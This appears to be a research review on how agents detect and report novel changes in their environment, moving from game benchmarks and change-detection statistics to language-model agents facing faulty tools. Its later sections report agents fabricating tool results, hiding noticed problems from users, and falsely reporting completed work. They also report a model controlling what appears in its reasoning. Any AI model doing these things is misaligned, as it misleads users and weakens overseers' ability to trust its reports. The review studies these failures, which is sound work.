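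Goel and colleagues, who developed a later version of this agent, build the limitation into their definition. A novelty is anything that the agent cannot derive from what it knows, and the kinds of things it can represent set a hard limit on the novelties it can capture. They also sort novelties by their effect on the agent's plans, which helps to explain why some are harder to detect:

- An **obstructive** novelty makes an action fail, so the agent may discover it while following its plan.
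- A **prohibitive** novelty leaves the agent with no working plan until it learns something new.
- A **beneficial** novelty allows a shorter plan, but the old plan still works, so the agent has to notice the change by looking around.

This version combines logical expectations with statistical ones. For example, the component that predicts how other characters behave checks whether an action was unlikely rather than impossible. The agent can therefore detect changes that contradict none of its rules, but it can also raise false alarms.

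### Falling success rates in Angry Birds

The simplest detectors use only how often the agent passes its tasks. All four NovPhy agents that had to detect novelty themselves used such detectors. Gamage and colleagues tried two types. One compares the pass rates in two consecutive groups of 5 or 10 tasks and reports a novelty if the two rates differ by more than a set amount. The other takes the agent's normal pass rate as known from training and reports a novelty if the rate over the last 5 or 10 tasks is too many standard deviations away from it.

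Suppose an agent normally passes 70 per cent of tasks, and the second type of detector uses the last 10 tasks with a limit of 1.5 standard deviations. The standard deviation of the pass rate over 10 tasks is about 0.14, so the detector reports a novelty when the agent has passed four or fewer of them. If a change makes every task impossible, the detector reports it after about five tasks, close to the average of 4.75 that Datalab, the planning agent, needed when reversed gravity cut its pass rate to zero. But the agent will also pass four or fewer tasks by chance in about 5 per cent of groups of 10 normal tasks, so false alarms are hard to avoid.

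The output is again a yes-or-no flag. The number of standard deviations could serve as a score, but the agents report only their estimate of the task in which the novelty appeared.

Gamage and colleagues tried 12 combinations of detector and settings, and for each agent kept the one with the highest share of correctly detected trials. They seem to have chosen it using the same trials they report, so the published results probably overstate the agents' performance. Even so, Datalab and Eagle's Wing, another planning agent, each detected only about 45 per cent of changes correctly.

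| Novelty | People | Datalab | Eagle's Wing | Random Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New colour | 100% | 65% | 57% | 23% |
| New fan | 95% | 49% | 42% | 24% |
| Stronger updraught | 90% | 44% | 49% | 17% |
| Magnetic objects | 95% | 42% | 46% | 55% |
| Slingshot on the other side | 100% | 27% | 28% | 1% |
| Reversed gravity | 96% | 44% | 35% | 40% |
| Updraught pushes down | 92% | 43% | 55% | 39% |
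| Storm after the first bird | 97% | 46% | 46% | 26% |

The gap between people and agents is largest when the slingshot moves. Every person noticed the move, but the two planning agents detected it in little more than a quarter of trials, even though they failed every task afterwards. Their pass rates on some of these tasks may have been low before the change, leaving little room for a drop. They may also have raised false alarms. Gamage and colleagues don't report how often this happened, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

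The human players were volunteers aged 20 to 35 with little or no experience of Angry Birds. They had some advantages over the agents besides the shorter trials. They had to say after every task whether they had detected a novelty, so they were probably looking for changes. More importantly, they could use everything on the screen, while the agents' detectors used only a record of passes and failures.

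The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what an agent could detect with the information available to it. The game can send agents a list of the visible objects, with their outlines and colours. A detector that compared this list with the objects in normal tasks, much as the Polycraft agent does, could report a pink pig before the first shot. It would miss the stronger updraught, which looks exactly like the normal one. An agent would have to predict an object's path through the air and compare it with the actual path to detect that change.

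## Why are the reported probabilities hard to calibrate?

A weather forecaster can check a 70 per cent chance of rain against thousands of past days, wet and dry. The designers of an open-world agent have plenty of normal games to learn from but no examples of the change their agent will face, and they usually don't know how often such changes happen. The agent's observations also depend on one another and on its own actions, so it can easily overestimate the strength of its evidence.

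### The missing base rate

Suppose an agent observes something that is 20 times more likely in a changed world than in a normal one. To get the probability of a change, it has to multiply this ratio by the prior odds, which reflect how common changes are. If the prior probability is 1 in 50, the prior odds are 1 to 49, so the new odds are 20 to 49 and the probability is about 29 per cent. If the prior probability is 1 in 1,000, the new odds are 20 to 999 and the probability is about 2 per cent.

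Changes are far more common in benchmarks than they probably are elsewhere. For example, every trial in the smart-home test by Holder and colleagues contained one. If the change is equally likely to begin on any day from 30 to 50 and has not begun before day 40, the chance that it begins that day is 1 in 11. An agent given this schedule should assign that probability before reading any sensor data, and by day 50 it should be certain that the change has begun.

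The agents in that test didn't know the schedule. But a team that adjusts its agent's probabilities to match the results of such trials builds the benchmark's base rate into the agent. The agent would then overstate the chance of a change in a real home, where months might pass between comparable changes.

Anyone who knows both base rates can correct for this by multiplying the agent's odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones. For example, an agent that was well calibrated on a test where half the cases were novel might now report a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 in 1,000 cases is novel in actual use, the corrected odds are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.009.

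It would therefore help if agents reported the strength of their evidence separately and let users supply the prior. But users rarely know how often unforeseen changes happen, since few people keep records of them.

### Many chances for a false alarm

A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per game sounds reliable. If false alarms are independent, though, only 74 per cent of trials are still free of them after 30 normal games, and 61 per cent after 50. To keep 95 per cent of trials clean over 50 games, the rate per game must be

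$$1 - 0.95^{1/50} \approx 0.001$$

or about 0.1 per cent. An agent that tests for novelty at each of the 200 steps in a CartPole episode could afford only about one false alarm in 195,000 steps.

An agent can demand stronger evidence from each game, but then it misses any change that makes every game only slightly odd. The CUSUM chart avoids this by adding up evidence over several games. Suppose an agent's surprise score averages 0 in normal games and 1 after a change, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases and a bell-shaped distribution. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a score *x* is then *x* − 0.5, and the chart keeps the running total

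$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + x_n - 0.5)$$

The detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold *h*. In normal games each term averages −0.5, so the total keeps falling back to zero. After the change each term averages +0.5 and the total climbs. Because the total can't go below zero, a long normal period doesn't build up a deficit that later evidence has to overcome.

A standard approximation gives the average waiting times for this example:

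| Threshold *h* | Normal games until a false alarm | Novel games until detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 119 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 338 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 938 | 10.3 |

Each step up in the threshold makes false alarms roughly three times rarer and delays detection by about two novel games. This trade-off is good, but it depends on knowing the size of the change. If the change raises the average score by only 0.5, the same chart with a threshold of 5 takes about 38 games to detect it.

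CUSUM can be hard to tune in practice. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* tuned CUSUM's settings for the RIQN method separately on each of four Atari games. The chosen values differed between games by a factor of at least 100,000, yet RIQN still raised many false alarms.

A detector can have a long average time to a false alarm and still raise many false alarms at the start, as *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out. For example, a detector that raises a false alarm in game 1 half the time, and otherwise in game 1,999, averages 1,000 games to a false alarm but spoils half of all trials in the first game. Evaluators who count a trial as lost after one false alarm need a limit on the probability of any false alarm, which often means a longer detection delay, as *Non-partitioned e-detectors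 for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes.

### What a conformal test martingale guarantees

A conformal test martingale provides such a limit without assuming any particular distribution. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses it to decide when a prediction model needs retraining, and describes it as a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed.

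The method ranks each new score among all the scores so far and converts the rank into a number *p* between 0 and 1. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, these numbers are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each observation by

$$1 + \varepsilon\,(p - 0.5)$$

where ε is −1 for a bet on low ranks, 1 for a bet on high ranks and 0 for no bet. With ε = −1, a *p* of 0.1 multiplies the capital by 1.4, and a *p* of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Vovk and colleagues spread the capital over all three bets and shift a little of it between them at each step.

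While nothing changes, the multiplier averages 1, so the gambler can't expect to make a profit. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the capital *S* ever reaches a threshold *c*:

$$P(S_n \ge c \text{ for some } n) \le \frac{1}{c}$$

With a threshold of 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, however long the trial lasts. This solves the problem of repeated testing, as long as the scores are exchangeable.

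The limit on false alarms doesn't guarantee that the method will detect a change quickly, or at all. With the bets above, the capital can grow by at most half at each step, so it needs at least 12 observations to get from 1 to 100. The actual delay depends heavily on the score. Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality of white wines and then switched to red ones, with a threshold of 100 and the same limit on false alarms for each score. The median delay was 55 wines when the score was the prediction error of a neural network. It was 720 wines when the score was the absolute error of a different model, and in at least a quarter of those runs the method never raised an alarm.

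The capital also tends to shrink during a long normal period, and the gambler has to win it back before raising an alarm. Versions based on CUSUM avoid this by comparing the current capital with its earlier values, but they guarantee only a minimum average time to a false alarm. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes software that can instead keep restarting the bets, which makes the test more sensitive to late changes while still limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

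Even with better bets, a long normal period may still delay detection somewhat. For a newer martingale, *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) proves a bound on the delay that grows with the square root of the number of normal observations, so a normal period four times as long doubles the bound.

If nothing changes, an agent that raises an alarm at a capital of 100 has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. Turning this into the probability of a change requires a base rate. If the agent treats the capital as a likelihood ratio of 100 and the prior probability of a change is 1 in 1,000, the posterior probability is about 9 per cent rather than 99 per cent.

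### Observations that repeat the same evidence

Exchangeability is a strong assumption for an agent that acts, because its successive readings depend on each other. In CartPole, a pole that leans at one time step still leans at the next, and one collision can make a whole series of readings look strange.

Suppose such a collision produces 20 odd readings in a row, each 1.3 times as likely in a changed world as in an unchanged one. An agent that treats them as independent multiplies the ratios and gets 1.3²⁰, or about 190. With a prior probability of 1 in 50, it puts the probability of a change at about 80 per cent. If the 20 readings amount to one piece of evidence, the ratio is only 1.3 and the probability is less than 3 per cent.

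In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how such repetition affects a conformal test martingale, though in forecasting rather than with game-playing agents. Each forecast covered the next 96 time steps, so consecutive forecasts were checked against 95 of the same values. In a simulation where nothing changed, the martingale should have raised a false alarm in at most about 3 of 60 runs. It did so in 2 or 3 runs when forecasts shared no values, and in 58 or 59 when the values overlapped.

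The obvious remedy is to space out the observations. When Han and colleagues used only every 96th score, the guarantee held again in the simulation, provided that the scoring rule was fixed and correct. On real data, the share of runs with an alarm fell from between 63 and 67 per cent to 3 or 4 per cent, but no guarantee applied. Spacing also slows detection. A detector that used every 96th score found a lasting change in 43 of 45 runs, after a median of 400 to 500 time steps. It still raised alarms in 8 of 45 unchanged runs.

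An agent in a game can space its evidence naturally by calculating one score per episode. Normal episodes with independent random starts should be exchangeable if the agent stays the same. In similar work on robots, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses complete successful runs to set a threshold that limits the chance of any false alarm during a new run, and *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) lets the threshold vary over the course of a run. Correlation within a run is then not a problem, because the whole run counts as one observation.

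This still leaves the problem of repeated testing across runs. If the limit is 1 per cent per run, the chance of getting through 50 independent runs without a false alarm may again be as low as 61 per cent. An agent could feed the scores for whole episodes into a martingale, but it would then need at least 12 novel episodes to raise an alarm with the bets and threshold described above. That delay is acceptable in a trial with 100 novel games, but very slow in one with 40.

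### An agent that learns changes its own evidence

An agent that retrains after every game soon learns to predict a changed world well, so its surprise falls. Its reported probability of novelty may then fall too, even though the change is permanent.

Han and colleagues found this effect when they introduced a lasting change and monitored two versions of the same forecasting system. In the 960 time steps after the change, a detector that monitored the errors of the original, frozen model raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs. It raised no alarms when it monitored the errors of the version that kept learning, which had adapted to the change within 96 steps.

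An agent could therefore keep a frozen copy of its original model to judge whether the world has changed. This is probably the best remedy available, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. The frozen models' errors were correlated, and a martingale that monitored them using every score raised alarms in all 45 of the runs that had no added change.

The remedy is also likely to work less well for an agent that acts. In forecasting, the frozen and learning models receive the same data. In a game, the learning agent chooses the actions, so it may lead its frozen copy into situations that are normal but unfamiliar. These could then be flagged as novel, as happened when the world-model agent flagged the back of a door because it had rarely seen one.

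An agent's report can affect what it learns next. In the smart-home test, agents received the correct activity labels only after they had reported a novelty. Holder and colleagues see this as a way to discourage agents from delaying reports to avoid false alarms. But it also means that an agent that is only 30 per cent sure of a change has a reason to report a higher probability, because raising an alarm gets it data for retraining. Evaluators who want honest probabilities should give agents the same feedback regardless of what they report.

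### Setting a threshold without examples of novelty

Designers can set a threshold from normal data alone. The simplest rule is to record the agent's surprise score in *n* normal episodes and raise an alarm when a new score exceeds all of them. If the episodes are exchangeable, the next normal episode triggers a false alarm with probability 1/(*n* + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent requires 999 recorded episodes.

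That rate is an average over all the sets of episodes the designers might have recorded, and an unlucky set gives a worse threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) shows how to choose a stricter threshold that keeps the rate below a target with a stated probability. With the simple rule above, designers need about 3,000 normal episodes to be 95 per cent sure that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

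Extreme-value curves can reduce the amount of data by extrapolating beyond the largest recorded value. For the Weibull curves in their CartPole agent, Boult and colleagues give the threshold δ that corresponds to a chosen probability *p*:

$$\delta = \mu + \sigma\,\big(-\ln(1-p)\big)^{1/\xi}$$

For the ball-speed curve in the earlier example, a *p* of 0.99 gives a threshold of about 4.15. The accuracy of this extrapolation depends on how well the curve fits. Boult and colleagues used Weibull curves for all 64 quantities for simplicity, and they acknowledge that other curves might suit quantities without a fixed limit, such as speed.

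All these methods control only how often the agent flags a normal world as novel. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) sets such a threshold for a robot's world model and states that its guarantee covers only data like the training data.

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, claim to guarantee a rate of detecting novel transitions. Their detector uses five neural networks that learn to reconstruct the agent's next state from its current one, and flags a transition if none of the five errors falls below a threshold. To guarantee a detection rate of 95 per cent, they set the threshold so low that only 5 per cent of the errors recorded in the training environment fall below it.

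About 95 per cent of normal errors also lie above this threshold, so a detector with a single network would flag about 95 per cent of normal transitions. It would catch at least 95 per cent of novel ones if novelty makes the errors larger, but only because it flags almost everything. Prashant and colleagues concede that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate, and they use five networks to reduce it. But requiring all five to agree can also reduce the detection rate, so the original guarantee no longer follows. More generally, normal data alone can't guarantee that an agent will detect every change, because some changes produce the same scores as a normal world.

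The detector is still useful without the guarantee. In tests on four simulated environments, half of them with unaltered episodes, its overall AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. It scored higher overall than the four comparison methods, including in CartPole, where altered pole lengths ranged from 0.1 to 5.

Some teams invent novelties to stand in for the hidden ones. OTACON's team, for example, used its own mock novelties to decide how often the agent should retrain after detecting a change. Using invented novelties to convert a score into a probability is riskier, because the result depends on the samples. Suppose a team uses a heavier cart as its sample novelty, and a high surprise score occurs in 2 per cent of normal games and 60 per cent of games with the heavier cart. If normal and novel games are equally common, the agent should report a 0.97 probability of novelty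 for that score. But if the hidden novelty produces that score in only 4 per cent of games, the correct probability is 0.67.

Testing on types of change not used in tuning at least exposes this error. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends such testing as the best defence against detectors that overfit a public set of anomalies. But evaluators can use each hidden set of changes only once before designers start to learn from it, and good calibration on one set doesn't ensure good calibration on the next.

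### Changes that leave little evidence

An agent can't be expected to report a change that doesn't affect its observations. If the only sign of a novelty is the colour of the cart, and the agent receives only positions and speeds, its best estimate of the probability of novelty is the base rate.

Boult and colleagues' formal framework classes such cases as a type of nuisance novelty. It measures regret, or how much worse an agent's action turns out than the best possible one. World regret is based on everything the evaluators know, while observation regret is based only on what the agent can observe. A novelty is a nuisance when the two differ significantly, for instance when evaluators penalise an agent for missing a change it couldn't have seen. Boult and colleagues say evaluators should either avoid such novelties or account for them in their measures.

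Many changes are detectable in principle but harmless. In the same work, a CartPole controller that simulated each possible push before choosing one performed as well as before across a reasonable range of new values for gravity and push force, even though its simulations still used the old values. A steady sideways force on the cart did reduce its performance, because that force changed which push was best.

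Some harmless changes are easy to detect. Boult and colleagues count a change as harmless to their CartPole agent if the agent's failure rate stays within two standard deviations of its normal average. By this test, novelties at the agents level were harmless in 93 per cent of trials, and the agent detected all of these novelties. It nearly always missed the relation and interaction novelties, which were harmless in 98 to 99 per cent of trials. This similarity in harm fits the researchers' view that the misses came from the choice of quantities to monitor.

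Undetectable changes also distort calibration. If a benchmark has 50 normal and 50 novel games, and half the novel games look normal to the agent, the agent sees nothing unusual in 75 games, 25 of which are novel. To be well calibrated on this benchmark, it has to report a 33 per cent chance of novelty whenever a game looks normal. An agent tuned this way would be useless as a warning system where changes are rare.

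Evaluators could avoid this by scoring the undetectable changes separately, but they would first have to identify them. The usual grades of easy, medium and hard don't help, because novelties that are harder to adapt to are often easier to detect. In the smart-home test, even the difficulty of adapting didn't consistently match the grades. One novelty added pretend walks to the resident's day, 6 in the easy version and 18 in the hard one. The hard version caused the largest initial drop in accuracy, but the agent recovered from it in fewer days, probably because it had more examples to learn from.

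### Measuring how detectable a change is

In *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains*, Pinto, Xue and colleagues propose a measure of detection difficulty that doesn't depend on any particular agent. They apply it to Angry Birds objects that look normal but have a different physical property, such as mass or friction. A player can detect such a change only by making the object move in a way that the property affects. For example, a block with unusual friction has to slide, because its fall would look normal.

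The calculation assumes an ideal player who knows exactly how normal objects move and notices every deviation. For a given game, a program works out which objects the player can hit, which others would move as a result, and whether the altered object would then give itself away. It combines two numbers, both between 0 and 1:

- **Probabilistic interaction difficulty** is based on the share of reachable targets that would reveal nothing. If every target would reveal nothing, the program simulates the most informative shot and checks again with the next bird. It then divides the sum of these shares by the number of birds.
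- **Best-shot interaction difficulty** is the share of the birds that the player uses up before a shot reveals the change, if each shot hits the most informative target. It is 1 if no shot reveals it.

Suppose a player has three birds. No target reveals anything on the first shot, but half of the targets do on the second, including the best one. The probabilistic difficulty is (1 + 0.5)/3, or 0.5, and the best-shot difficulty is 1/3. Pinto and colleagues averaged the two in their experiment, which here gives about 0.42. If the altered object is out of reach for the whole game, both difficulties are 1 and no player could detect the change.

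In a test of the measure, 20 volunteers each played 10 normal games and then 15 novel ones, in which pigs fell more slowly, wood was four times as bouncy or stone was five times as durable. For all three novelties, the share of volunteers who noticed the change was highest in games the measure rated easy and lowest in those it rated hard. Everyone noticed the slow pigs in the easy games, and nobody did in the hard ones. Since the novelty was the same in both, the arrangement of the objects alone can determine whether a change is detectable.

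The number of shots before detection mostly followed the ratings too, except for the durable stone, which people detected with fewer shots in the medium games than in the easy ones. Some players used extra shots to confirm what they already suspected.

A measure like this would let evaluators tell an agent's poor calibration from a lack of evidence. They could draw one reliability diagram for changes that are easy to detect and another for those that are hard to detect, and leave out games with a difficulty of 1.

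The measure has been checked only against people, and an agent that receives different information may find other changes hard to detect. It also requires full knowledge of the novelty and a set of physical rules written for Angry Birds, including constants found by experiment. Evaluators could write similar rules for another simulated game, but outside a benchmark they don't know the novelty in advance, so they can't calculate how detectable it is.

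## Do language-model agents say when their environment has changed?

Language-model agents usually report a change in their environment when there is an explicit sign of it, such as an error message. They report it much less reliably when a tool keeps returning answers that look normal but are wrong. Most of the evidence dates from the second half of 2026 and concerns agents that call software tools to read files, search or make bookings.

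Unlike a game agent, a language-model agent needs no command like REPORT_NOVELTY, because it can mention a change in any message it writes. But someone then has to interpret the message, and evaluators often use a second language model to do this. The agent may also have no instructions about reporting. An AIBIRDS agent had to send a probability for every game, whereas a coding agent can finish its task without mentioning the change.

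A language model also has no fixed record of normal experience. The Weibull CartPole agent learned from a known set of 3,000 normal runs. A language model's training text may include manuals for several versions of the same tool, so evaluators can't be sure that a renamed parameter is new to it. Two of the benchmarks below avoid this problem by using invented environments, so "normal" means whatever the agent experienced earlier in the same test.

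An agent can fail to notice a change. It can also notice the change in its private reasoning, the text that many models write before they answer, but not tell the user. Or it can tell the user and then fail to adapt, for example by giving an answer it has just called doubtful. A user who sees only the final message cannot distinguish the first two cases, and in both the agent can fail without warning.

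### Finding a changed rule in an invented world

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest match to a novelty trial. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds in which coloured cells move, grow or react to clicks, with one change-detection task for each world. The agent first explores a world for as long as it chooses, then enters a test version in which one rule changes at some point. The agent is told in the prompt to expect this change and to select "I found the change!" as soon as it detects it. It then looks back through the test and picks the frame in which the change began.

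The last step provides an estimate of when the change started, which the report formats for game agents lack, and the score depends on that estimate. Suppose the first observation that the old rules can't explain comes at step 40. Choosing step 39 or 40 earns 1 point, and choosing any earlier step earns nothing. Later choices lose points gradually. By the published formula, step 60 earns 0.89, step 80 earns 0.71, and an extremely late choice still earns about 0.20.

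In a check that the researchers added in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 19.8 per cent on change detection, its lowest score on the benchmark's three kinds of task. Across all three, it scored 39.9 per cent. The best of the five models in the original comparison, o3, scored 27.5 per cent overall. The overall human score is 90.2 per cent. It comes from 517 participants but represents good players, because the researchers took the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem.

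An agent could come close to Opus 4.6's average score of 19.8 per cent without detecting anything. The agent's own actions usually have to trigger the change, and random actions trigger it within 1,000 steps in about 80 per cent of runs. An agent that acted at random for 1,000 steps and then chose the last frame would therefore average at least 16 per cent. Opus 4.6 may have reached its score differently, with a few exact answers and many zeros, but the average is little evidence that it detects changes reliably.

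One reason may be that models explore less systematically than people. The human participants often reset a world and repeated similar actions, which makes it easier to see what each action does. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. All these models are out of date as of December 2026, and newer ones may do much better.

### Tools that fail or change during a task

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, October 2026) tested six models as agents: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning, and similar pairs from DeepSeek and Qwen. The agents did 24 ordinary tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, and one tool call was made to go wrong partway through. Three of the faults (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) produced an error message. The fourth let the call succeed but altered the result, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60 per cent.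 A language model that wasn't told which trials contained a fault judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| What the tool returned | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Error message | 91.3% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| Normal result | 26.8% |

The unnecessary complaints in the last row change how the second row should be read. If the agents would have made them whether or not there was a fault, they noticed only about 44 per cent of the wrong values. Their complaints would also be unreliable as warnings. If one result in 100 were wrong, only about 2 per cent of complaints about plausible-looking results would concern a real fault.

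However, some of the wrong values may have been impossible to notice. An agent can tell that a fuel level is wrong if it exceeds the size of the tank, but it may have no way to tell that a share price is 30 per cent too high. Kraishan gives no human comparison and doesn't estimate how many wrong values an ideal agent could have caught, so it is unclear how much better the agents could have done.

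Kraishan scored noticing separately from what the agent did next and from the final state of the task. The models with extended reasoning noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about equally often. Kraishan suggests that extra reasoning helps a model find alternatives more than it helps it check results. Alternatively, these models may have noticed some faults without saying so, which the study counts as not noticing.

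*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (November 2026) likewise found that the type of fault matters more than the model. Agents recovered correctly in 19 to 68 per cent of runs with a fault, and confidently made up a result in 6 to 26 per cent. Fabrication reached 38 per cent for faults that returned partial data. Agents fabricated results when they accepted the faulty data before any retry, so these were mainly failures to notice the fault.

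The faults in Kraishan's study each happened only once, so they are closer to anomalies than to lasting changes. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) studies changes that last longer. Its agents work through five tasks using tools with random names, and must find out what each tool does by trial and error. Between tasks, the benchmark can swap some of the names, so a command that used to read files might now test a network connection.

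In the August 2026 results, 15 models completed all five tasks in an average of 32 per cent of episodes when the random names stayed the same, and 23 per cent when the names changed between tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode under both conditions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 45 per cent to zero. When the researchers combined the changing names with random failures and time limits, the average fell to 3 per cent, and even Claude Sonnet 5 completed no episodes.

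This benchmark scores only adaptation, so its scores do not distinguish an agent that missed the swap from one that recognised it but could not find the new names. Toh and colleagues describe behaviour that fits both explanations. Some agents kept testing beliefs that the change had made false. Others searched the tools exhaustively, although they could have used what they already knew to trace where each tool had gone.

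### Inputs that are defective from the start

The tests in laboratories' system cards (the safety documents that accompany new models) are different because the tool or input is missing from the beginning, so there is no normal period to remember and no detection delay to measure. The model only has to compare what the user wants with what it has. A missing tool or input should be fairly easy to notice, so the results probably depend more on whether the model admits the problem than on whether it notices.

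OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test in which the search tool a task would normally need is unavailable. OpenAI counts how often the model's final message fails to acknowledge this. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, such as false reports of completed work, GPT-5.6 Sol was dishonest four times as often. These ratios show a clear improvement between the two models but not how common the failures are. OpenAI ran the tests without the standard instructions its products use to prevent such behaviour, so users of those products would probably see fewer failures.

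Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) covers similar failures. According to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic used two sets of 500 prompts, one calling for tools the model doesn't have and the other referring to missing attachments or context.

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) separates disclosure from the rest of the task more completely. Its benchmark has 100 tasks with five kinds of tool failure, and in some versions the user also pressures the model. The failed result is fixed before the model writes its answer, so every model starts from the same evidence. If a model reports a success that the evidence doesn't support, the evaluators know it wasn't because the model chose a different tool or met a different fault.

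*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), also from September, found that agents report a tool failure honestly when they are told about it. Most invented values came from cases in which the agent had to infer the failure. Adding one sentence that named a failure state to the prompt reduced dishonesty about tenfold. The agent could then answer with a fixed label that a simple program can find, which in effect gave it a report command.

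### Mentioning a problem and answering anyway

A warning doesn't always stop an agent from using a bad result. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (November 2026) studied 15 real online services that can return wrong data without reporting an error. When a monitoring program attached a warning to a suspect result, the agents' stated confidence dropped and many of them mentioned the warning. But they still tended to give a number, and 70.1 per cent of answers after a warning were wrong. A short addition to the prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" reduced this to 18.2 per cent.

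A prompt like this could also make agents withhold correct answers, so evaluators should test it on sound results too. Its effect still suggests that some agents recognise a problem but lack an accepted way to act on it. In a related result from the command-line tests by Singh and colleagues, models such as Grok-4.20 often recognised the hidden change without revising their strategy.

Telling agents to look for problems has worked less well. When Kraishan added an instruction to check briefly whether each tool result was as expected, the two Claude Haiku 4.5 models noticed 59.6 per cent of plausible wrong values, compared with 60.6 per cent without it. A short warning did help in an earlier study that Kraishan cites, but the models in that study were judging a single output on request instead of carrying out a longer task. These results suggest that prompts can improve disclosure more easily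 than noticing, although the evidence on noticing comes from only one pair of models.

### Which failures can the studies tell apart?

| Study | When the problem begins | Noticing | Disclosure | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warrier and colleagues | During the test | Scored together with disclosure | Scored together with noticing | Not scored |
| Kraishan | During the task, for one call | Judged from what the agent writes | Not scored separately | Next action and final state |
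| Toh and colleagues | Between tasks | Not scored | Not scored | Tasks completed |
| Singh and colleagues | At the start | Judged from transcripts | Not scored separately | Change of strategy |
| OpenAI, search test | At the start | Not scored | Final message | Not scored |
| Zhu and colleagues | Before the answer | Not scored separately | Claims in the answer | Useful recovery |

None of these studies reliably measures how often agents notice a change while reasoning but don't report it. Kraishan tried to separate agents that missed an anomaly from agents that noticed it and explained it away, but the judge model and a human coder disagreed too often about these categories. The main results therefore use only a yes-or-no judgement, and even on that the judge model matched the human in only 86 per cent of the trials both had coded.

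Reading a model's private reasoning would help show whether it noticed a change, but a model may notice one without mentioning it there. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and better able to control what it writes there. Those findings concern misbehaviour rather than changed environments, but they weaken any method that relies on a model writing down everything it notices.

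### How well calibrated is their stated confidence?

Language-model agents tend to be overconfident in long tasks. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues asked agents before, during and after a task how likely they were to succeed (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, February 2026). Some agents predicted a 77 per cent chance of success but succeeded 22 per cent of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than those made afterwards, even though the agents had less information. Calibration was best when the researchers asked the agents to look for bugs in the work.

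*Last Step Matters* (August 2026) tracked agents' confidence through long tasks, 30.77 per cent of which succeeded. The agents' average confidence fell from 77.05 per cent halfway through to 64.99 per cent at the end, and their expected calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.342. Both errors almost exactly equal the gap between average confidence and the success rate, so the agents were overconfident at practically every level of confidence they stated.

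*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (June 2026) found the same bias with three different methods. It suggests that once an agent has committed to an action, it has an incentive to justify it. Agents' stated confidence can still help rank attempts by how promising they are, but it needs correcting before anyone uses it as a probability. A correction based on normal runs may fail after the environment changes, because the success rate could fall much further than the agent's confidence.

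All three studies compare confidence with success at the task. No study appears to have scored a language-model agent's stated probability of a change against a known change point. Confidence in success is a poor substitute, because an agent may be certain both that a parameter has been renamed and that it can finish the task. It may also doubt that it can complete a hard task in an environment that hasn't changed.

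AutumnBench could provide the missing test fairly easily, since its evaluators know when each change becomes visible. They would have to ask the agent at every step for the probability that the environment has changed, add worlds in which nothing changes, and score the answers with a proper scoring rule.
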